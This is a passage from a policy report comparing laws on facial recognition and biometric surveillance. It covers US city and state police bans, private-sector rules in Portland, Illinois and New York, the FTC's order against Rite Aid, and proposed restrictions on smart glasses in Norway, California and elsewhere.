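The supervisors could settle the question themselves by amending the camera rules. That requires eight of their 11 votes until the end of 2026, and a simple majority from 1 January 2027.

The San Francisco Board of Supervisors relaxed the law further in December 2024. Its *Ordinance No. 284-24* (2024) removed the deadline for departments to seek approval of technology they already had in 2019, so they can keep using it until the supervisors decide. Departments also no longer have to report how often they share surveillance data with outside agencies. In return, the technology committee must publish the size of the approval backlog every six months.

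### Requests, tips and other gaps

EFF argues that a city must ban its staff from using the results of face recognition as well as the software, because they could otherwise ask someone else to run the search. Minneapolis police had used the county sheriff's system 237 times in five years, according to Biometric Update's *Minneapolis passes restrictions on facial recognition use by local police*. The city's ban, *Ordinance No. 2021-006*, written by councillor Fletcher (2021), therefore made it unlawful for the city to knowingly request, acquire or use face recognition results. The sheriff can still run searches for the county's own investigations, because a city ordinance does not bind the county.

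Police also receive matches they did not ask for. Boston lets its officers use these as evidence about a specific crime. The first draft of the city's 2020 ordinance did not require that the match be unrequested, so a detective could have asked the state police for one and then relied on it. *Report of Committee Chair* (Edwards, 2020) describes an amendment that excluded evidence generated "by or at the request of" the city. Berkeley, California, similarly allows evidence that its staff did not intentionally solicit.

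The limits on these exceptions are hard to enforce because they depend on what an officer asked for. A detective who emails a photograph to other police forces and asks whether anyone knows the person has not requested face recognition, although some recipients may use it. A similar email from a bank investigator led to the wrongful arrest of Kimberlee Williams.

Minneapolis and Oakland closed this gap by requiring staff to delete, and not use, any match they receive by accident. The Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) also requires a written report to the city's privacy commission and makes an exception for evidence that could clear a suspect. Under this rule, detectives may have to discard a correct lead in a murder case, even though nobody in the city broke the law to get it.

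| City | Who must comply | Search requested from another agency | Match received without a request | What people can win in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | City departments, but the district attorney and sheriff can opt out | Unclear since December 2019 | No breach if accidental and logged | A court order and legal fees |
| Boston | The city, its staff, contractors and vendors | Banned | Police may use it for a specific crime | A court order and legal fees |
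| Minneapolis | City departments, officers and employees | Banned | Staff must delete it | A court order |
| Oakland | The city and its staff | Banned | Staff must destroy and report it | A court order, legal fees and at least $1,000 |

Oakland's ban also covers the most technology. When the council amended the ban in January 2021, it cited a laser that the US Defense Department was testing to identify people by their heartbeat from up to 200 metres away. The amended ban covers remote identification by voice, gait or other bodily features, and EFF believes Oakland was the first city to ban government use of voice recognition. The ban also covers software that infers people's emotions, associations or activities from such features, so it might prohibit some of the behaviour-detecting cameras that France allows. The council also banned predictive policing software, which forecasts where crime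 will happen or who will be involved.

Broad wording can still leave it unclear whether a ban covers ordinary software. Boston police told the council that they wanted to keep BriefCam, the video search program that a French court later stopped the town of Moirans from using. They said they could switch off its face recognition and use it to search for objects. The final ordinance bans software that "performs face surveillance", but leaves it unclear whether this includes a program with that function switched off. Minneapolis has an exception for such software, much like San Francisco's for built-in face recognition.

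Edwards describes another Boston amendment as extending the ban to private surveillance under a city permit. But the clause the council adopted covers only permits for third parties acting on the city's behalf, so a stadium could still get a permit for an event where it scanned fans for its own purposes.

Some city bans include a procedure for relaxing or lifting them. In Minneapolis, the council can add an exception after a public hearing if it finds the exception consistent with preventing discrimination and protecting privacy. Santa Cruz, California, goes further in its *Surveillance technology ordinance* (2020), which prohibits face recognition only until the council finds that the technology has sound scientific support, protects civil rights and will not perpetuate bias. This amounts to a permit requirement with a demanding test. Written procedures like these do not weaken a ban much,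 since any council can repeal its own ordinance anyway. They also make departments argue their case in public.

Boston and Minneapolis also exclude unlawfully obtained matches as evidence, but only in proceedings under the city's own authority. State courts hear most criminal cases, and a city ordinance cannot control what evidence they admit. These clauses would therefore help defendants much less than their wording suggests.

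The city council in Portland, Maine, passed a ban in August 2020 without a right to sue, which the ACLU of Maine called an essential part of enforcement. That November, voters replaced the ban with a version under which people can collect at least $1,000 if they prove that the city unlawfully surveilled them, according to the Tenth Amendment Center, a group that campaigns for limits on federal power. AP reported that the measure would also make violations grounds for suspending or dismissing city staff. The council could not repeal the voters' version for five years, until late 2025.

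### State laws

Maine has the broadest state law. LD 1585, passed in 2021, bans face recognition in most areas of government, including public schools, and bans its use for surveillance. Police can request a retrospective search if they have probable cause to believe that an unidentified person in an image committed a serious crime, or if they need to identify someone who is dead, missing or in danger. The FBI or the state's motor vehicle bureau must run the search, so a second agency has a record of the request. Police cannot arrest someone on the basis of a match alone.

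According to the ACLU of Maine, the law was a compromise that the sponsor negotiated with the ACLU, the state police and the public safety department, and both houses passed it unanimously. It gave privacy groups a default ban, with exceptions for the searches that the police could best defend.

Vermont's 2020 law bars police from using face recognition until the legislature authorises it, and has no end date. The original law's only exception was for uses that would be legal with a police drone, which in practice means searching for the target of a lawful investigation and not for bystanders. In 2021, lawmakers added an exception for investigations into the sexual exploitation of children.

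By the end of 2024, 15 states had laws limiting police use of facial recognition, according to Laperruque's *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* (2025). Most of these laws regulate that use rather than ban it.

Some states require a judge's approval. Montana generally requires police to get a warrant before they search for a suspect's face. Washington State requires one for live identification and continuous tracking, except in emergencies and some searches for missing people. In Massachusetts, police need a court order for most searches, but they only have to show that the result would be relevant to a criminal investigation. That test is much easier to meet than probable cause, and it would give a judge little reason to refuse a search for any suspect caught on camera.

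Other rules apply after the search. Washington requires the authorities to tell defendants before trial that they used face recognition. This lets a defence lawyer challenge the match, but the disclosure may come after the defendant has spent months in jail. Alabama, Maryland and Washington do not let police treat a match as the only basis for probable cause, so officers cannot arrest someone on a match alone. These rules do less to prevent an arrest like Robert Dillon's, where police also had a line-up identification. Indiana's stricter rule on warrants covers that case.

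### Why Virginia reversed its ban

Virginia's 2021 law stopped local and campus police from buying or using face recognition unless the legislature expressly authorised it, but the law did not apply to the state police. At the time, Virginia and Vermont were the only states with outright bans on police use, according to the security industry magazine SDM.

The legislature gave its authorisation the following year, in a bill by Scott Surovell, a Democratic state senator, that took effect in July 2022. Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022) attributed this and similar reversals to a surge in crime and more lobbying by developers. New Orleans also relaxed its ban that summer. Republicans had also won Virginia's governorship and lower house in November 2021, when the ban's sponsor, Lashrecse Aird, lost her seat. But the reversal was not simply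 partisan, since Democrats still controlled the state senate.

Rising crime explains why lawmakers were under pressure but does less to justify what they did. Murders had risen across the country, including in places where police could use face recognition freely, and a few months was hardly long enough to judge a ban's effect.

Supporters had a better answer to the objection about errors, because the 2022 law allows only software that found the right person at least 98% of the time in a NIST test, with little variation between demographic groups. Lawmakers who had voted for the ban out of concern about racial bias could therefore change their position without dropping that concern. The standard is weaker than it sounds, because a test on good photographs is a poor guide to how well the software can identify someone from a blurred shop camera still.

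Biometric Update's *Facial recognition moratoriums, bans and un-bans wash across the United States* describes the replacement law as mainly subjective guidelines that allow broad police use. That is a fair description of the permitted purposes, which include identifying witnesses and victims as well as suspects, but the law also sets some firm limits. Police may not follow an identified person through public places in real time, and they may not use a match to establish probable cause in an application for a search or arrest warrant. The warrant rule forces detectives to find other evidence, but it has the drawback that the judge may never learn the case began with a software match.

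Virginia's ban may have been easy to overturn because it gave local police no exceptions, so opponents could point to any unsolved murder or missing child. Maine's law, which lets police use facial recognition in such cases, is still in force. Two states are too few to prove that exceptions help a ban last, and complete bans have lasted in cities such as Boston. Supporting a ban is politically easier when the police do not want the technology, and Boston's police told the council that they did not use it because it was unreliable.

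California's three-year moratorium on face recognition in police body cameras expired at the start of 2023. Phil Ting, an assemblyman who had backed the moratorium, then proposed a bill to allow police use of face recognition. The ACLU, his former ally, supported a competing bill to ban the technology on body cameras through 2034, Biometric Update reported. Neither bill became law.

### The bans in force and the turn to number plates

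No public body keeps an official list of city bans. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* counted roughly 18 cities with bans on police use by the end of 2020 and five more in 2021, but no new ones in 2022 or the first part of 2023. Wired's *5 Years After San Francisco Banned Face Recognition, Voters Ask for More Surveillance* (2024) put the number at about two dozen besides San Francisco. That is still the best estimate for early December 2026, though the ordinances it includes have very different exceptions. The Markup (2021) examined 17 of the bans and found police who said they could still use face recognition. The strictest state laws are Vermont's default ban and Maine's near-ban.

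New York, a much larger jurisdiction, could ban police use of facial recognition. An order by the state's education commissioner has banned the technology in schools since September 2023. The Ban the Scan coalition's policing bill would prohibit officers from using biometric surveillance and create a task force to study possible rules. None of the coalition's bills had become law by early December 2026. They expire with the legislature's two-year term at the end of the month, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

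City councils have also moved to restrict other surveillance tools, especially number-plate readers. Tempe banned these readers in October 2026, the first city in Arizona to do so, according to *Tempe becomes first in Arizona to ban all Flock-like cameras* (De Young, 2026). The ban covers readers from any supplier, whereas a city that only cancels its contract with Flock Safety, the best-known supplier, can still buy similar cameras from a competitor.

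In November, San Diego's council voted against the city's surveillance cameras (McWhinney, 2026, *San Diego City Council Cans Surveillance Cams*). Urbana, Illinois, has instead required council approval for new police technology and databases since August (WAND, *Urbana City Council passes sweeping surveillance tech regulations*). In Providence, Rhode Island, the council voted on 3 December to stop police from using Flock's license plate readers, but Mayor Brett Smiley has promised a veto (The Providence Focal, 2026, *Providence City Council Bans Flock License Plate Readers*).

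## Bans on face scanning by shops and venues

American limits on private face scanning come from a handful of state and local laws and from one federal regulator. Portland, Oregon, bans it, Illinois requires written consent, and New York City requires only a sign, though most of its council members now support a ban. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) barred one pharmacy chain from doing it. San Francisco's ban on face recognition applies to city departments and does not stop a supermarket there from scanning its customers. No federal statute prohibits private face scanning, and the United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, which makes such scanning unlawful for most European shops.

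### Portland's ban

The convenience store chain Jacksons Food Stores put face scanners in three of its Portland shops, the first in November 2018, according to Biometric Update's *The next battleground for facial recognition*. A camera scanned people as they approached, and the door stayed locked if the software matched someone with the company's list of unwanted customers. In September 2020 the city council voted unanimously to ban private use of face recognition in places open to the public, from 1 January 2021.

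The ordinance clearly covers a system like the one at Jacksons, but it is less clear what else it covers. Portland defines face recognition as an automated search that compares one face with many stored images, and bans technologies that use one. An advertising screen that guesses a shopper's age without searching a database therefore seems legal. One-to-one verification would seem legal too, but the council wrote an exception for people unlocking their own phones, which it would not have needed if the ban covered only searches. A cautious business would assume that the ban covers both uses.

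The ordinance sets no fine and gives no city department the job of enforcing it. Anyone "injured by a material violation" can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 for each day of the violation, whichever is greater. The court can make the business pay a successful customer's legal fees, but only if the customer demanded payment in writing at least 30 days before suing. The customer gets no fees if the business had already offered as much as the court awards, so a shop can limit the cost of a single complaint by settling early.

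Brian Norby and Jacqueline May sued Jacksons on 1 December 2022, in the first case under the ban. They said a Jacksons shop had scanned their faces four days after the ban took effect, according to Stoel Rives' *Class Action Suits Targeting Biometric Information Continue to Seek Large Payouts*. They claimed no specific loss beyond the violation of their privacy. In Larkins Vacura Kayser's *Class Action Complaint* (2022), they ask for more than $10 million for all customers whom the three shops scanned.

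How much Jacksons could owe depends on what "per day" means, as Stein points out in *Portland's Facial-Recognition Ban Sees its First Lawsuit; Baltimore's Ban Expires*. If customers can claim only for days on which the camera scanned them, someone who bought petrol once would get $1,000. If they can claim for every day the system was running, and it ran from the start of the ban until the lawsuit, the same person could claim about $700,000. The first reading is more plausible, because the second would give an occasional customer as much as a daily one. Even under the first reading, 10,000 visits would add up to $10 million, and three convenience stores could easily have had that many in nearly two years. No court appears to have settled the question.

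Baltimore also banned private face recognition in 2021 and, unlike Portland, made violations a crime. The ordinance was due to expire at the end of 2022 unless the council renewed it, and Stein found no sign that it did.

### Written consent in Illinois

Illinois allows businesses to scan people's faces with their written consent. Under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, a business must first tell each person in writing what it is collecting, why, and how long it will keep the data. Each person must then sign a "written release". The business must also publish a policy on when it will delete the data. The law covers fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the eye or face geometry, but not ordinary photographs.

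A factory that uses fingerprints to clock workers in can meet these conditions by adding a form to its hiring papers, but a supermarket with a camera above the door cannot, because it would have to stop each customer outside, explain the system and collect a signature before the camera measured their face. A shoplifter on the watchlist would also have good reason to refuse. As under the GDPR, the camera cannot scan only people who have agreed, so the consent rule effectively bans cameras that scan everyone who walks in.

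Under the Illinois law, a person can claim $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, plus legal fees. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held that people can sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. In 2023 it held that a company breaks the law again with every scan. The defendant in the 2023 case, the hamburger chain White Castle, estimated that it could owe its employees more than $17 billion for fingerprint scans.

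Lawmakers responded with an amendment that took effect on 2 August 2024. A person can now recover damages only once from a company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data in the same way. If a shop negligently scanned a customer every week for a year, the customer could previously have claimed $52,000 and can now claim $1,000. Large chains still have a strong reason to comply, because 100,000 customers could together claim $100 million.

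The first jury verdict under the law came in 2022, against the railway company BNSF. The jury found that BNSF had violated the law about 45,600 times by collecting truck drivers' fingerprints at its yards without proper consent, and the court ordered it to pay $228 million. BNSF argued that a contractor had collected the data, but the jury held the railway responsible. The judge later set aside the amount, and BNSF settled for $75 million.

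Cases about cameras are harder to prove than cases about fingerprints, because customers may not know whether software has scanned their faces. Four Illinois residents sued the retailer Target in 2024, alleging that it used face recognition on customers without their consent to catch shoplifters. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case that November, according to JURIST's *Federal court allows illegal data collection claims against Target to move forward* (2024). The judge ruled only that the allegations, if true, would amount to a violation. Target denies using the technology, MediaPost reports in *Target Must Face Privacy Claims Over Alleged Facial Recognition*.

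One of the four, Lindsay Schumm, became suspicious after visiting a Target shop, when LinkedIn notified her that one of the company's security managers had viewed her profile. ID Tech's *Target Faces Biometric Privacy Lawsuit Over Alleged Facial Recognition Use* presents the incident as a sign of face recognition. The incident alone is weak evidence, because a manager could have got her name from a payment card or loyalty account. A Home Depot customer sued the hardware chain in 2025 over alleged face scans at its self-checkouts, then dropped the case within three months. Bloomberg Law's *Home Depot Customer Drops Suit Over Self-Checkout Facial Scan* (2025) gives no reason, and he can still sue again.

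Companies' decisions to withhold products are better evidence that the law works. When Amazon added face recognition to its Ring video doorbells in December 2025, it left the feature out in Illinois, Texas and Portland. Texas also has a consent law, though only its attorney general can enforce it. Amazon could have tried to collect consent from visitors in Illinois, but evidently considered this impractical or too risky.

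The Illinois law does not apply to government agencies, their contractors or most banks. It also does not expressly stop a business from turning away people who refuse to sign a written release, and its definition of a release allows an employer to require one as a condition of employment.

### The order against Rite Aid

The FTC can act against businesses' use of face recognition without a specific law on it because Congress gave the agency power over "unfair or deceptive" business practices. In December 2023 it used that power against Rite Aid, then one of the country's largest pharmacy chains, which accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition. The company had filed for bankruptcy two months earlier (Meyer, 2023, *Rite Aid 'left its customers facing humiliation,' says FTC*).

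According to the FTC's complaint, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. It built a watchlist from tens of thousands of images, many of them blurred stills from security cameras or pictures taken on employees' phones. When the system reported a match, staff followed customers, searched them, told them to leave or called the police. In one case, staff searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match.

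The FTC said that Rite Aid's system had produced thousands of false matches and was more likely to do so in shops in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. One person's image set off more than 900 alerts in five days, at over 130 shops in cities as far apart as New York and Los Angeles. Anyone who compared these alerts would have seen that most had to be wrong. The FTC said Rite Aid did not test the system's accuracy before using it or track how often it was wrong afterwards. The company also told staff not to reveal to customers that it was using face recognition.

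Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had stopped using the system more than three years before the settlement. The order still required it to delete the images and any software developed from them. If Rite Aid resumed face recognition after five years, it would have to test the system, tell customers about it and stop using it if the company could not control the risks.

The order applied only to Rite Aid and rested on the company's careless use of face recognition, not on any finding that shops may never use it. Another chain that tested its software, used good photographs and trained its staff could scan every customer and have a fair chance of satisfying the FTC. As a ban, the order achieved little, because Rite Aid closed its last shops in October 2025, with more than three years of the ban left. It was more useful as a warning to other retailers, though it did not deter all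 of them.

### New York's sign rule and Madison Square Garden

New York City's rule on biometric data, in force since July 2021, lets shops scan faces if they put up a sign at the entrance, but bars them from selling the data. A customer can sue a shop for $500 over a missing sign, but only after giving it 30 days to put one up.

In January 2026 customers at a Wegmans supermarket in Manhattan noticed signs saying that the company would collect, store and share biometric data, including faces, voices and eye scans. *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition* (Guerrero, 2026) describes the signs and the campaign that followed. The rule requiring such signs revealed the scanning and gave lawmakers a case to cite. But customers can still only accept the scan or shop elsewhere, and shopping elsewhere becomes harder as more shops install cameras.

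A sign is even less useful to someone who has already bought a ticket. Madison Square Garden used face recognition to keep out lawyers whose firms were suing the company that owns it. At Radio City Music Hall, another of the company's venues, staff turned away a mother accompanying a Girl Scout troop because her law firm was involved in a case against the company.

Visitors sued the company under the existing rule, arguing that it profited from their biometric data by using it to discourage lawsuits. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024 because the rule forbids profiting from a transaction in the data, such as a sale, but not from using the data at the door.

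Opponents gained two further arguments in the summer of 2026, when hackers published data on the Garden's visitors. The company's records could be stolen, and they included a three-page dossier on Evan Greer, who runs the digital rights group Fight for the Future and campaigns against the company's use of face recognition (Lane, 2026, *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'*). A spokesperson for the Garden replied that people have always recognised each other's faces and that this is now done electronically. But a doorman could not memorise the faces of everyone who works at dozens of law firms, and the company could hardly have enforced its policy without the software.

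### The proposed ban in New York

A bill by Shahana Hanif, a council member from Brooklyn, would ban businesses open to the public from identifying or verifying customers by face, eye, voice, fingerprint or gait. It is broader than Portland's ban, which covers only faces. It would also stop businesses from selling or sharing biometric data, and let customers sue for up to $5,000 for each intentional or reckless breach. A companion bill would ban the technology in apartment buildings.

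Hanif first proposed the ban in 2023 and reintroduced it on 29 January 2026, as Int. 213. On 14 August, supporters announced that Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration and 28 of the council's 51 members backed it. Mamdani endorsed the bill himself in an interview with Wired in November, according to S.T.O.P., a New York group that campaigns against surveillance.

Majority sponsorship is not enough to bring the bill to a vote, because the council's speaker, Julie Menin, largely controls the agenda. She had not endorsed the bill by August. On 13 November S.T.O.P. was still urging the council to act, and the bill appears to have still been in committee in early December.

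Retailers defend face scanning mainly as a way to prevent theft. Guerrero reports that the supermarket chain Fairway says many shoplifters are repeat offenders whose thefts raise prices for everyone. This is a reasonable case for recognising known thieves, but it would be stronger with figures on how much theft the cameras prevent. Neither of the two main business groups that testified against the bill in March provided such figures.

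Avery (2026), in *The Real Estate Board of New York to The City Council Committee*, argued on behalf of the city's property owners that a ban would stop venues from recognising known threats, such as a violent man under a court order to stay away from his former partner. He also objected to the bill's requirement for written consent to other collection of biometric data, because shops cannot get consent before people walk in. He is right about that, and the Illinois law works as a ban for the same reason. Avery would instead let customers opt out, but a shop would have to store the face templates of those who did in order to recognise them.

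The Partnership for New York City's *New York City Council Committee on Technology Int. 213-2025* (2026) calls for a security exemption like the one in Washington State's law. That exemption would undo most of the ban, since shops mainly scan faces for security, as Rite Aid did. The Partnership's case for allowing voluntary services is stronger. The bill appears to ban these too, but a fan who chooses to enter a stadium by face scan, with an ordinary gate beside it, knowingly gives up most of the privacy she loses.

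The bill's treatment of consent is unclear. The official summary in *NYC Council Introduction 213* (2026) describes both a ban on identifying or verifying customers and a duty to get written consent before using biometric recognition. An absolute ban would leave little to consent to. The council could resolve this by explicitly allowing voluntary gates, which would meet the Partnership's objection without letting shops scan everyone.

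Hanif's main argument is that people can replace a bank card after a leak, but not their face. "You cannot cancel your face," she told the March hearing (Biometric Update, *New York City lawmakers push sweeping restrictions on private sector biometric surveillance*). The theft of the Garden's data made that argument more concrete. She also fears that immigration agents could obtain shops' data, but acknowledges that this is still theoretical.

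### The ban on personalised pricing

The council has moved faster on surveillance pricing, which means charging customers different prices based on data about them, such as their browsing or shopping history. On 12 November 2026 it voted 44–5 to ban the practice online and in shops, and the city can fine a company up to $1,000 for each transaction. Kim (2026), in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*, reports that council members cited Target's app, which showed a television at $499 to people inside a shop and $599 to people in its car park.

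Menin sponsored the pricing bill herself, which helps explain why it passed while the face scanning bill was still pending. The two bills also cover different practices. Under the pricing ban, a supermarket may not recognise a regular customer by her face and charge her more for milk, but it may still scan her face to look for shoplifters, or keep a record of her visits, as long as it puts up a sign.

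### What each rule leaves to notice or consent

Two common uses show how the rules differ. In one, a supermarket scans everyone who enters to look for known thieves. In the other, a stadium lets fans register their faces for faster entry and keeps an ordinary gate for everyone else.

| Rule | Supermarket scan of everyone | Voluntary stadium gate | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portland's ban | Banned | Apparently banned | Customers can sue for their losses or $1,000 a day |
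| Illinois's consent law | Unlawful without everyone's written consent | Allowed with written consent | Customers can sue for $1,000 or $5,000 |
| The FTC's order | Banned for Rite Aid for five years | Does not apply to stadiums | The FTC can go to court |
| New York's present rule | Allowed with a sign | Allowed with a sign | Customers can sue for $500 if the sign stays missing |
| New York's proposed ban | Banned | Apparently banned | Customers can sue for up to $5,000 for a deliberate or reckless breach |

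Portland's ban and Illinois's consent law have almost the same effect in supermarkets. The Illinois law still lets people choose to use their faces as tickets, and it has already survived a First Amendment challenge in a trial court, so other states would probably find it the safer model. Portland's rule is simpler to apply because courts do not have to examine consent forms or decide whether customers understood them.

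The technology journalist Kashmir Hill has pointed out that the Illinois law stopped the owner of Madison Square Garden from using face recognition to keep lawyers out of its Chicago theatre. A theatre might get consent more easily than a supermarket, since most people buy tickets online and the 2024 amendment confirmed that an electronic signature is enough. A venue could refuse to sell tickets to anyone who did not agree to face scanning. It would still need separate consent from anyone who came on a friend's ticket, but the lawyers it wanted to exclude would have to agree to the scan or stay away. In Portland, the scan would be banned even if they agreed to it.

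## Smart glasses, delivery robots and driverless vehicles

Smart glasses usually belong to a private person, whom most bans on face recognition do not cover. They also have harmless uses, such as taking holiday pictures or reading a menu aloud to a blind person. Unlike a face-scanning camera that a shop owner has chosen to install at a fixed address, they move with the wearer, so the same pair can pass through a street, a school and a changing room in one afternoon.

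Delivery robots and driverless taxis belong to companies, which makes them easier to regulate. Most attempts to ban them are about crowded pavements, safety or jobs rather than identification.

### What smart glasses record

The best-known smart glasses are Meta's, which look like ordinary Ray-Bans or Oakleys. People bought more than 7 million pairs in 2025 (Austin, 2026, *Newsom vetoes measure that would have penalized the use of smart glasses*). Wearers can take photographs, film short videos or stream live, and a small light on the frame comes on while they record. The glasses send the pictures to an app on the wearer's phone. If the wearer asks Meta's AI assistant about something in view, the picture generally goes to Meta's servers for analysis.

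People other than the wearer may see video recorded by smart glasses. Consumer Reports, an American consumer group, says that Meta sent raw video from its glasses to contractors in Kenya, who labelled it for AI training and saw bathroom visits and sex. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes this in *SB 1130* (2026), its analysis of a bill on wearable cameras.

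In 2024 two Harvard students used Meta's smart glasses to identify strangers on the street. They streamed video from the glasses to Instagram, while a computer took faces from the stream and searched for them online. It found names and often addresses.

Meta has worked on a face recognition feature called NameTag for its smart glasses. In June 2026, WIRED found unreleased code for it in the glasses' phone app. The feature did not appear to be switched on, and Meta said it was only exploring the technology, according to Horne (2026) in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*. The app was on 50 million phones, and Meta removed the code a day after WIRED found it, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*. Meta could presumably restore the code in an ordinary update, and bystanders would see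 no difference.

The recording light is a weak safeguard. Consumer Reports cites news reports of people offering to disable it for as little as $60, and online sellers offer dark stickers to cover it. *Smart glasses privacy reckoning* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July Meta was making the light harder to tamper with but was also testing glasses with always-on sensing. A light that never goes off would tell bystanders very little. Techsponential's *Meta Connect 2026* (2026) reports that Meta added models without cameras in September. These are better for privacy, but they may make it harder for a doorman to tell which glasses can film.

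### The household exemption

The GDPR does not apply to individuals who process personal data for "purely personal or household" purposes. Without this exemption, anyone who kept a family photo album or an address book would have to comply with data protection law. The exemption also covers much of what people do with smart glasses. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines on video devices give the example of a tourist who films a holiday and shows the video to friends and family. The tourist is exempt even if strangers appear in the video.

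The exemption ends when the wearer publishes the video for anyone to see. The Court of Justice of the EU decided this in 2003 in a case about a Swedish parish volunteer's web page, and applied it in 2019 to a Latvian who filmed police officers and put the video on YouTube. He could still argue that he was acting as a journalist, for whom the GDPR has separate rules. The exemption also excludes anything connected with a job or business. WIRED has described popular influencers who wear Meta's glasses to film their attempts to pick up women on beaches and at nightspots. In Europe, they would have to comply with the GDPR both because they publish the videos and because their filming is connected with a business.

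The law is less clear when someone films constantly in public but publishes nothing. In 2014 the Court of Justice considered the case of František Ryneš, a Czech man who had put a camera on his house after someone broke his windows. The camera also filmed the public footpath and the house opposite, so the Court held that the exemption did not apply. The same reasoning could cover glasses that record all day, since they point outwards at public space. But a court could distinguish a fixed camera that films the same neighbours for months from glasses worn on a walk.

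No court appears to have decided whether a wearer who looks up a stranger's face out of curiosity is exempt from the GDPR. Even if the wearer is exempt, a company that supplies the search or keeps the pictures for its own purposes must still comply, and it would need one of Article 9's exceptions to process the faces. In Europe, regulators therefore have a much stronger case against a company that offers a feature like NameTag than against its customers. The AI Act also exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

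### Bans on glasses by place

Most of the bans adopted in 2026 cover places that already control who comes in and what they may do there. New York's state courts have banned smart glasses since 20 July, according to Reuters' *Factbox-Countries weigh banning smart glasses over privacy concerns* (2026). The rule covers any eyewear or headwear that can record, including those with prescription lenses. Visitors must hand theirs over before they enter, so anyone who depends on the lenses needs a spare pair. Constantin puts the number of courts at 1,240.

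Courts in England and Wales have also prohibited Meta's glasses, and British cinemas are introducing restrictions. *Some places have already banned AI glasses* (Parvez, 2026) lists courtrooms, schools and theatres among the places with bans. Filming was already unwelcome or illegal in most of them, so the new rules mainly mean that staff no longer have to prove someone was recording.

Norway's government wants to go much further. On 5 October it proposed a temporary ban on smart glasses in selected places, with a group of experts to advise on permanent rules, according to the digital ministry's announcement, *Vil innføre midlertidig forbud mot KI-briller* (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, 2026). The main candidates are places where privacy matters most or where children gather, such as clinics, gyms, schools and playgrounds. ABC News' *Privacy concerns put smart glasses under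 scrutiny as Norway seeks temporary ban* (2026) reports that the ban could also extend to concerts, parks, beaches, museums and shopping centres. Private use would remain legal, but a ban covering all those places would leave people few public places to wear the glasses other than the street.

Before the proposal, the previous digital minister, Karianne Tung, had wanted stricter rules but no ban. Within about a week of her departure, her successor, Torgeir Micaelsen, said he was considering one, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Digitaliseringsministeren vurderer forbud mot KI-briller*. By then several municipalities and schools had banned the glasses at the education minister's request, and Oslo had banned them in its schools in August. Micaelsen is open to an exception for blind people, whose national association has pressed for one. This seems right, since they have the most to gain from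 glasses that describe what is in front of them, though staff could then no longer treat every pair as a breach.

The government first promised a bill as soon as possible, but now aims for spring 2027, according to Digi.no's *Universiteter jobber med forbud mot KI-briller* (2026). Some universities have started writing their own rules. A draft at NTNU, in Trondheim, would ban all use of smart glasses, with penalties of exclusion from campus for students and disciplinary measures for staff. NTNU's director, Bjørn Haugstad, said people should be able to move around the campus without worrying that someone is recording them.

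### Bans on the product or a function

Digi.no's *SV vil forby KI-briller* reports that the Norwegian left-wing party SV wants to ban smart glasses unless they qualify as an assistive device. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Forbrukerrådet* reports that Norway's consumer council has asked the government to examine bans on the glasses and on face recognition in them. The council also argues that opticians should take responsibility for what they sell. A sales ban would be easier to enforce than a ban on wearing the glasses, because Norway has far fewer opticians than people who wear glasses, but it would also stop customers from buying a pair just to listen to music or film their own children.

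Germany already has a law that might cover smart glasses. It prohibits making, selling or owning devices that look like everyday objects and are particularly suited to, and intended for, secretly recording people. In 2017 the Bundesnetzagentur used an earlier version of the law against Cayla, a talking doll with a hidden microphone. Smart glasses look like an everyday object, but it is harder to show that their maker intends them for secret recording. Meta's best defence is the light that shows when its glasses are recording.

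The EU has no law specifically on smart glasses, and the European Commission has not proposed one. Reuters reports that the European Data Protection Board has commissioned a study of the glasses' "social acceptability", and that Veronika Cifrová Ostrihoňová, a member of the European Parliament, has urged the Commission to consider action.

California came closest to an American law. Its Senate passed SB 1130, by Eloise Gómez Reyes, by 30 votes to 8, and the Assembly later approved an amended version. The bill combined several kinds of rule:

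- It would have made it a crime to film people with a wearable device, without their explicit consent, in private areas of a business such as changing rooms.
- It would have banned disabling the recording light, and selling tools to do so.
- From 2028 it would have banned the sale of wearable recorders without a sufficiently prominent light, sound or other signal, according to the bill summary published by CalMatters, a Californian news organisation.

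Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September. *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules* (Sataua, 2026) reports that he acknowledged the privacy risk but objected that the definition of a wearable recording device was too broad. His objection was reasonable, at least for the version that the committee analysed in July, which covered anything worn on the body that could record or could transmit the data it received to another device. Read literally, that includes a fitness band that sends the wearer's pulse to a phone.

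Newsom also argued that California already bars people from recording others without consent in private spaces. This argument is less convincing, because the state's main criminal law on filming people as they undress applies to a "concealed" camera, and Consumer Reports doubts that it covers glasses worn in plain view. But the bill itself had a larger gap, because it protected people only where they could reasonably expect privacy. It would have done nothing about the influencers on the beach, whom the committee cited as a reason for acting, and it did not restrict face recognition.

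The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, opposes special rules for smart glasses. Writing for the foundation, Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses* that governments should use existing laws against misuse and that Congress should pass a general privacy law. This approach would avoid definitional errors like California's. But Congress has failed for years to agree on a general privacy law, and most existing American laws don't protect people filmed in the street.

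Portland's ban on private face recognition does not prohibit smart glasses themselves. A customer in a café there may wear Meta's glasses but may not use them to identify someone at the next table.

### Glasses for immigration officers

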